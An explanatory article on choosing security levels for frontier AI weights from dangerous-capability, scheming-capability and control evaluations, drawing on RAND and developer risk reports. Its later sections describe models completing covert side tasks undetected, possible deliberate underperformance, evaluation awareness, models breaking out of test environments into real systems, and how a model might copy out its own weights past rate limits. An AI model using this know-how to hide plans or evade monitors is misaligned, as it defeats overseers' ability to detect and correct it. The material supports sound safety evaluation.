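# How dangerous-capability evaluations inform the choice of security level for frontier AI models

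## Model weights, security levels and dangerous-capability evaluations

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on these models to test how far they could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it by themselves. The results inform several decisions, including the choice of a security level. A security level describes how strong an attacker the developer must be able to keep away from the model. A model that could help a terrorist group build a weapon needs better protection than one that could not, and the evaluations are meant to show which kind the developer has.

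### What a thief would take

A thief would target a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, estimated at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

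A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights, because anyone who has the files can copy them and the developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's machines. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A thief can also get around the developer's protections. Some of these are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can remove the refusals with further training. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, judged that this would almost certainly take less than 1% of the original training cost, or less than $780,000 for a model that cost $78 million. Filters on prompts and answers, account checks and bans all run on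 the developer's own systems, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) ranked the removal of safety training as a much more damaging consequence of theft than the lost intellectual property.

Developers need two separate kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, guard against misuse of a model through its normal access routes. Weight security is meant to keep attackers from stealing or altering the weights. Suppose a model can coach a beginner through recovering a dangerous virus. Deployment safeguards stop a user who asks for this help in the company's app. The model refuses, a filter catches rephrased requests, and the user eventually loses the account. But if a bribed employee smuggles the weights out, the buyer can retrain the model to comply,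 however good its refusals were. Stronger weight security would make that theft harder, but it would not stop the user in the app from misusing the model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the measures required for storing a model's weights from those required for using the model. To clear a model for release, expert testers attack it with its refusals and misuse detection in place. To decide how securely to store the weights, the company looks at the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, since a thief could retrain it. A model can therefore pass the release test and still need strong weight security. Anthropic kept this division in a later version, with one standard for resisting persistent misuse and another for protecting weights from theft.

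Using a model can overlap with stealing it, because a customer with ordinary access can, in principle, query it often and cleverly enough to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation. RAND counts both as ways of stealing the model. Securing a model's weights serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

### RAND's attackers and levels

The defences a system needs, and their cost, depend greatly on whether the attacker is a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service. After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection a system needs to withstand attacks in that class.

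| Attacker class | Roughly equal to | Budget for the operation | Typical examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
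| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
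| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. So whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 depends partly on whether a state would make stealing it one of its few top priorities. Insiders are in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND identifies them as one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level. The wording of the definitions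 is also weaker at the highest level, where "can likely thwart" becomes "could plausibly be claimed to thwart".

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software, using exposed passwords or finding a less well-guarded copy. Others involve suppliers, the machine-learning software or physical break-ins. One category covers attacks through people, such as bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. Experts rated how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Tricking staff into giving up access scores 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, and 4 for OC3.

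As a starting rule, RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters, then adjusted the placement on expert advice. Bribery becomes feasible at OC3, so programmes for detecting insider threats begin at SL3. Attacks that read secrets from a computer's stray emissions score 1 up to OC3, so protection against the simplest of them begins at SL4. Nine of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's table score 1 up to OC3, which puts them out of reach for everyone but states (the accompanying text gives the number as eight).

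A low score covers only a single operation, so it understates the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings. SL2 mostly means applying standard security measures everywhere. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, the encryption keys are kept in a dedicated management system, and outside reviewers test the defences.

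At SL3, the developer has to assume an attacker may already be inside. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and an attacker would have to get past two independent layers of security.

At SL4, the developer no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The developer isolates the storage, puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it, and uses confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. Because the weights are so large, the speed limit makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice.

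SL5 requires the developer to keep the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who enters the storage site is supervised, and the weights have eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The security-level scale is easier to trust at its lower end. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued heatedly about output speed limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore rests on a much more contested judgement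 than a claim to have reached SL2, which refers to fairly settled practice. RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not as a standard to certify against. Strength in one category of security also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so excellent network security doesn't protect against a bribed engineer.

Researchers have nonetheless continued to use the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker classes to research know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because it is also found in conversations and people's memories. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between completing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few much lower.

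The security levels relate measures to likely outcomes but, as RAND says explicitly, do not specify what outcome a given model requires. Choosing a level for a model therefore requires knowing what the model can do.

### Capability, uplift and thresholds

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. Assuming misuse is reasonable when considering theft, since a thief who wants the weights in order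 to do damage will misuse them. The thief can also retrain the model, so its good behaviour in the developer's app doesn't show how it will behave afterwards.

Measuring a model's ability alone can mislead, because a model may answer hard virology questions and still add little to what a determined person could find in a textbook. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54%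 of the other group succeeded, because odds are the ratio of successes to failures.

That effect is large, but it was measured on a written task. A trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. The two findings are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out require different skills. The laboratory result also comes from models that are now well behind the frontier.

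CSIS stresses that the same model can pose very different risks depending on whether its user is a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state. A model that teaches basic virology would help a beginner a great deal but would be of little use to a state laboratory that employs virologists. A test of uplift on students is therefore weak evidence of how much a government would gain.

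A developer's policy calls for stronger protection when such findings show that a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, set one threshold at the point where a model's help would enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a biological or chemical threat.

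Evaluators give most attention to a few domains:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The fear is that a model could stand in for expertise that takes years to acquire. Materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill remain real obstacles, more so than in any digital domain.
- **Cyberattack.** A model that finds and exploits software flaws meets few physical obstacles, and progress has been fast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
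- **Automated AI research.** A model that can do the work of AI researchers could help whoever holds it to build further, more dangerous models. The harm is indirect, and a rival developer or state with plenty of computing power would gain far more than a lone criminal.

### From test result to security level

The proposal that evaluations should set security goes back at least to May 2023. Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that evaluation results should inform training, deployment, transparency towards outsiders, and "appropriate security". They named the attackers to consider (insiders, outsiders up to nation-states, and the model itself) and suggested security measures such as two-party approval for infrastructure changes. They did not sort these attackers or measures into levels, so a developer with a worrying evaluation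 result would have learned that it needed strong security but not how strong.

Anthropic gave a first answer that September with a ladder of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling pathogens. If access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, the company had to harden its security until non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic chose this standard because it expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, and it left stronger protection against states for higher levels. It worked out the security measures in consultation with the RAND researchers whose report was still in preparation.

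In December 2023 OpenAI said it would rate each model before and after applying its safeguards. It would use the rating after safeguards to decide on release and the rating before them to guide security, because a thief need not keep the safeguards. The company would also consider which actors might steal a model, and these depend on the model's dangerous abilities. In one of its examples, a model scores "high" on persuasion, so the company must prevent theft by the "relevant actors", which would likely include foreign disinformation groups. Both companies have since issued newer documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

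The required security level therefore depends on who would plausibly steal the model, which in turn depends on what the model can do. If evaluations show that a model would let people with modest training make a biological weapon, a well-resourced terrorist organisation would have reason to steal it. RAND places such organisations in OC3, so the weights need at least SL3. If the evaluations show instead that the model could automate much of AI research, the obvious thief is a state with its own AI programme, and the weights need SL4, or SL5 if that state would make the theft a top priority.

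However, the person who steals a model may not be the person who uses it. An amateur who wants a biological weapon may be unable to break into an AI company but able to download weights that a more skilled group has stolen and posted online. The security level has to protect against the most capable attacker with a reason to steal the model, who may be far more skilled than the novice whose uplift the evaluation measured.

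## Choosing the kind of test that answers the question

To choose a security level, a developer needs to know what a thief could do with the model. Frontier developers also test for a different danger, that the model might work against the people running it. For that, they need to know whether the model could deceive them and whether their safeguards would hold if it tried. Developers often publish all these results in one long document, where readers can easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

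Since at least 2025, Anthropic has assessed the danger of people misusing models separately from the danger of models causing harm by their own actions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted that misuse was the main reason the company's scaling policy had come into force so far. They rated the risk that a deployed model would contribute to a catastrophe by its own actions as very low but not fully negligible. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the independent evaluator METR, covers the same kind of danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

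### Three questions and the decisions they inform

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out what someone could do with a model. They often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals.

A scheming-capability assessment tests whether a model could deceive its developer if it tried. Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing a misaligned goal and hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Testers instruct the model to keep a secret or carry out a task unnoticed, and measure how well it does. They don't have to know the model's goals, because they are checking only whether it could hide bad ones.

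A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to defeat them. The developer assumes the model has the worst intentions, has testers attack the safeguards as the model might, and estimates how much harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The result depends on both the model and the safeguards, so it can change when the developer alters either one.

| Test | What the testers examine | Assumed adversary | Output | Decision it informs |
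|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model's harmful abilities, with its refusals out of the way | Chiefly a person who misuses the model, including a thief with the weights | An estimate of uplift or ability, for comparison with a capability threshold | The security level for the weights |
| Scheming-capability assessment | The model's ability to reason, keep secrets and act without anyone noticing | The model, supposing it had hidden goals | A judgement of how reliably the model could hide a plan | How far to trust an argument that the model is not scheming |
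| Control evaluation | The developer's safeguards, with the model working inside them | The model, supposing it tried to defeat them | An estimate of how much harm would get through | The model's permissions inside the company, and the oversight of its work |

A model could have every ability that scheming requires and never scheme, so testers need other methods to find out whether models act covertly. Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, puts models in situations where covert behaviour would help them reach a goal, but never instructs them to use it. It found lying, sabotage of useful work and deliberate underperformance among frontier models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

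In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whose skills a new weapon would require. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. It also found the model among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Only the weapons finding bears directly on how much a terrorist group would want the weights.

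Anthropic offers this model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, for general access, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has fewer. The weights are identical, so a thief who stole one would also have the other. The company therefore can't justify weaker security for the weights on the grounds that most customers use only the more guarded version.

### One model through all three tests

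In this invented example, a developer gives 50 biology students a helpful-only version of its model, Heron, and asks each to write a protocol for recovering a dangerous virus. Another 50 students do the same task with only the internet. Experts judge 30 of the Heron group's protocols feasible, and 10 of the other group's. Under the developer's policy, that much help to novices crosses a capability threshold. A well-resourced terrorist organisation would have reason to steal such a model, so the developer sets the security level at SL3.

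Next, the testers give Heron 200 ordinary programming jobs, each with a second task to complete without anyone noticing. Heron succeeds twice. In the other runs, it either fails at the second task or mentions it in the reasoning it writes out before acting. If Heron had a hidden goal of its own, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now. The developer can therefore treat six months of staff use without any observed scheming as meaningful evidence that Heron has no such goal.

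The developer also wants Heron to work on the company's own software. Testers assume that Heron is hostile and act out 100 attempts at sabotage under each of two sets of permissions. One attempt would have done serious harm when Heron could only propose changes for staff to approve, compared with 20 when it could also change the rules about who has access to which systems. The developer lets Heron propose changes but doesn't let it change the access rules.

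These decisions depend very little on one another. If Heron had completed the hidden task in 100 of the 200 runs, the six quiet months would be much weaker evidence, but the terrorist organisation would want the weights just as much. If the students with Heron had done no better than those without it, the developer would no longer have a biological reason for SL3, but it would still have to keep Heron away from the access rules.

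The hidden-task result alone doesn't show that Heron is harmless or can stay on lightly guarded servers. A thief with bad intentions would run Heron on their own computers, where it would have nobody to deceive, so it wouldn't matter that it is bad at keeping secrets. It would help the thief with the virus as well as it helped the students.

The good control result is no reason to worry less about theft. Close oversight of Heron lowers the chance that it will sabotage the company's software, but does little to prevent theft and, like the filters in the company's app, would not apply to a stolen copy.

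The virus result also isn't evidence that the model is scheming. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the observation that a model causes this kind of harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Knowing virology doesn't show that a model would make the attempt. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than any of its earlier models, and also apparently the best-aligned model it had released. It still rated the overall risk as higher than for earlier models, though very low, and pointed out that skill in software and cybersecurity made the model better at working around restrictions. Greater capability is a good reason for caution because scheming would do more damage if it occurred.

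### Testing whether a model could hide a plan

Researchers were building such tests before Mythos Preview. In 2024 Anthropic described evaluations of four kinds of sabotage: steering people towards bad decisions, slipping subtle bugs into software, hiding dangerous abilities during testing, and undermining oversight. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), a Google DeepMind team tested two abilities it considered prerequisites for successful scheming. Five tests covered stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and eleven covered situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. The team argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. It found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models of the time.

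This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. However, it works only while the model does badly on the tests, and only if the testers have brought out everything it can do.

The argument was harder to make for Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the model widely inside the company, often with little human involvement, and released it only to a small set of customers. Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations of the model included a trial of how much it helped people write virology protocols. To assess scheming, the company separately tested the model's ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

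**Opaque reasoning** is the ability to do complex work without writing out legible reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. Anthropic had little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete and accurate, since earlier studies had found that models left out important and unflattering information. Its narrower claim about Mythos Preview was that if the model needs to reason through many steps in writing to do something hard, the steps it relies on should be visible in the text.

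Several findings supported this claim. Mythos Preview did better at software engineering when it had more room to reason, and it could handle much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. It did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on a private code in the exact wording. It gained a little from meaningless filler text, such as a string of numbers, so it can do some useful computation unrelated to the words it writes. Anthropic considered this kind of computation much weaker than ordinary written reasoning, because the model can't use it to build one step on another.

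One training error weakens the evidence. In 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, the software that scored Mythos Preview's work could see the model's reasoning. Such scoring can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic did not know whether it had significantly affected Mythos Preview.

**Secret keeping** is the ability to do a task without mentioning it. A model might be unable to avoid writing about a hidden task, even if it doesn't need to. Anthropic tested this with SHADE-Arena, a set of exercises that give the model an ordinary task and a secret side task. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a private test that Anthropic thought was closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending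 on the setting.

In another test, the company gave each model a password to keep secret, then had an AI investigator try to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models could keep the password reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ahead of its more capable immediate successor, Mythos Preview.

A success rate of 3.8% is low for a single task, but an AI agent may do thousands of tasks. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 54%. But the model would also fail about 19 times, and any of those failures might expose it. A model that could judge well when an attempt would succeed would avoid most of these failures.

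**Careful and decisive action** is the ability to act at the right moment and hold back otherwise. Anthropic had no test designed for it, so it adapted the side-task exercises by telling the model to act only when confident of success. With the best prompt, Mythos Preview attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected in about 35% of its attempts. The same prompt lowered its success rate per attempt on the private test. Anthropic concluded that the SHADE-Arena result was either a coincidence or a sign that the model could judge its chances more easily on those tasks. The company also tested whether models could take a harmless action at a chosen, very low rate. Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors, and all the models failed under more realistic conditions.

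Anthropic took these results as moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview could not carry out complex covert tasks reliably. Most of the weaknesses it acknowledged could make the tests underestimate the model's ability to hide things. The side-task exercises put the secret in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model already had. Anthropic also didn't train the model specifically for these tests, and it couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose. It is reassuring that neither extensive work on the SHADE-Arena prompts nor using a version trained to comply with harmful requests significantly raised the model's success rate. Still, none of the tests reproduced the actions Anthropic was worried about, such as secretly copying out the weights.

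By August, Anthropic was also arguing that its newer models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. This is the first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The section mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by Anthropic's own account, many of its other claims fail if this one is false. Anthropic infers that its models have no dangerous hidden goals partly because it has seen no sign of any, and that inference depends on the assumption that the models would have had trouble hiding them.

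Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but was sceptical of the evidence because it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert abilities might notice that it was being evaluated. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) could not provide an independent measurement because it was based solely on Anthropic's own report.

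The claim has since become harder to defend. Mythos 5.1, which did well on covert side tasks, came out the following month. By then Anthropic had also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, because it had become less certain after its models broke into real systems during security tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

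In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for November's Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out that investigators using tools to read the model's internal state found signs that it had treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. These signs appeared in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how far good behaviour in the audit predicts good behaviour elsewhere. A developer deciding what such a model may do unsupervised should therefore rely less on the absence of visible scheming.

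### Where the questions meet

The three tests inform different decisions, but some results matter for more than one. If a model could underperform on purpose without anyone noticing, it could hide a dangerous ability, and the developer might then choose too low a security level. Evidence from a scheming-capability assessment therefore affects how much the developer can trust a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

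A test of a model's hacking skill helps show which attackers would want to steal the model. It also shows how capably the model could attack the developer's own systems, which the developer needs to know before giving it access to them.

The overlap is clearest in the security measures. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, as RAND recommends, to slow down a thief copying the weights. The limit would also slow down a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer, because it would have to move the same files through the same connection. The company also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, which hinders both a corrupt engineer and a model that has obtained one engineer's password.

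Anthropic designed its security for model weights with human attackers in mind, though, and a model can be in a stronger position than those attackers. In April the company said that its protections covered most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not the most capable state attackers or insiders who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic also acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. A model with enough access would be in much the same position as the insiders not covered by the protections. The developer can't assume that a security level chosen to stop outside thieves is enough for such a model, and needs to run a control evaluation before widening the model's permissions.

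Limits on outbound data also don't help against a model that does damage from inside the company, for example by tampering with safety research. They don't stop a customer from misusing the model through the company's app either, because the answers to a few dangerous questions take up almost no data.

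## Working out what stolen weights would add to the danger

RAND defines each of its security levels by the attackers it is meant to stop, so after an evaluation the developer still has to work out which attackers the model would attract. It can ask, in turn, who would want the weights, who could steal them, who could run them, and what those people could then do that they couldn't do before.

The person who steals a model's weights may not be the person who uses them. The user needs servers full of AI chips, which a small group can rent, and after that each job is fairly cheap. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 could work through a long simulated cyberattack for about $85 at advertised prices. But few organisations other than states and large companies have enough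 chips to run thousands of copies around the clock.

The last question is the hardest, because the answer depends on what each attacker already has, including its own experts, paid access to the model and models that anyone can download. For three capabilities that evaluators test, the answers are roughly these:

| | Helping novices with known biological agents | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Automating AI research |
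|---|---|---|---|
| Who would want the weights | Terrorist groups, small cells, lone individuals | Criminal gangs, intelligence agencies | States with AI programmes, rival developers |
| Who could steal them | The best-resourced groups (OC3); the rest would need a leaked copy | Major gangs (OC3) and states (OC4) | States (OC4, or OC5 for a top priority) |
| Who could run them | Anyone able to rent servers | The same, for a few attacks at a time | Organisations with large computing clusters |
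| What they could newly do | Get expert guidance without refusals | Attack more targets, faster, with fewer skilled people | Build stronger models sooner |
| Security level | SL3 | SL3, or SL4 if states would gain much | SL4 or SL5 |

### Novices, hackers and rival developers

For known biological agents, stolen weights would add most to the danger from criminals and small groups, since states already have the expertise. Anthropic assumed in its August 2026 risk report that AI would not much change what well-resourced groups could do with such agents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mostly rejected the distinction between well-resourced groups and others, because making a task much easier matters even for a group that could have managed it anyway. Still, people who start with almost nothing gain the most, and SL3 is meant to stop the most capable groups of that kind.

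A model that could help design new weapons would benefit even a state laboratory. Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced actor would attempt such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the top figures gives a 1 in 500 chance for one actor, or roughly 1 in 50 for ten. Mowshowitz thought several of these estimates were too low. A theft could raise the total risk by giving more actors a capable model without safeguards.

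Software flaws attract both criminals and states. A gang might use a stolen model to do work it could never hire enough experts to do. A state already has skilled hackers, so it would mainly gain by running more operations at once. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) judged that AI's help across all the stages of an attack was a more pronounced risk than its use to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) at scale. A developer can therefore start from SL3 to protect against gangs, and move to SL4 if its tests show that the model would also make experts much more productive.

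A model that automates AI research usually calls for the highest security, even though it harms nobody directly and does the same work as the developer's own staff, such as writing training code and running experiments. This is partly because of who would try to steal it. Only states and large developers have enough chips to use such a model fully, and a state that considers AI decisive for its military could make the theft one of its few top priorities.

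The gain would also grow over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year. If a stolen model doubled the pace (an invented figure), the reduction would be eightfold. After a year, a state short of chips could then do work that would otherwise take nearly three times as many chips. The models it built this way might also be good at hacking or weapons design, and the original developer would have no say in how anyone tested or guarded them.

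Anthropic already has a model that would interest such a thief. Its August report describes an internal-only model, "Model 2", that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before. Mowshowitz argued that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic's protections still did not cover state attackers.

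### What a thief could have for nothing

Stealing a model helps a thief with a harmful task only if the model does that task better than any model that anyone can download. The value of a theft is therefore the gap between the stolen model and the best freely available one. This is a counterfactual comparison between what happens after the theft and what would have happened without it.

As of late 2026, models with downloadable weights, called open-weight models, trail the best closed models by about four to seven months. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the top open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier at hacking. In overall ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation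 (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. AISI found a shorter lag on short tasks than on long ones. On 70 exercises testing specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

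A model may need less security as freely available models catch up with it. Suppose a developer had protected Opus 4.6 only because of its short-task hacking skills. Once GLM-5.2 was free to download, a thief who wanted those skills had little reason to steal Opus 4.6, and the developer could have considered relaxing its security. But in the long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled, so stolen Opus 4.6 weights would still have helped a thief planning a complex break-in.

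An open model can justify weaker security for a closed one only if it matches the closed model on the ability that set the security level. AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else, so its results couldn't justify weaker security for a model whose danger lies in biology. The published lags also don't fully measure what a thief would gain, because they compare open models with released closed models, and someone inside Anthropic's systems could take an unreleased one such as Model 2.

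According to RAND, a standard state operation can take a year, which is longer than the lag. A spy who set out to steal one particular model might find an equally good one online before finishing. But a state is more likely to work its way into the company and take whichever model is newest when it gets in.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, and as much of its reasoning as possible, and trains another model to produce similar text. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but outsiders can do it covertly. Outsiders don't need the weights to do this, so even SL5 storage wouldn't stop them.

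On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and systems that automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover reasoning that the developer hides. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on the country's AI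 development.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. A thief with the weights would have the whole model at once. Distillation also takes the skill and computing power to train a model, so mainly states and rival developers could use it instead of theft. A terrorist group would have to wait for one of them to publish a distilled model, which Anthropic considers unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

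Anthropic has tried to make its models less useful to distillers by summarising their reasoning. For Fable 5, it also had a smaller model paraphrase much of the text Fable 5 wrote between actions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's report, Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

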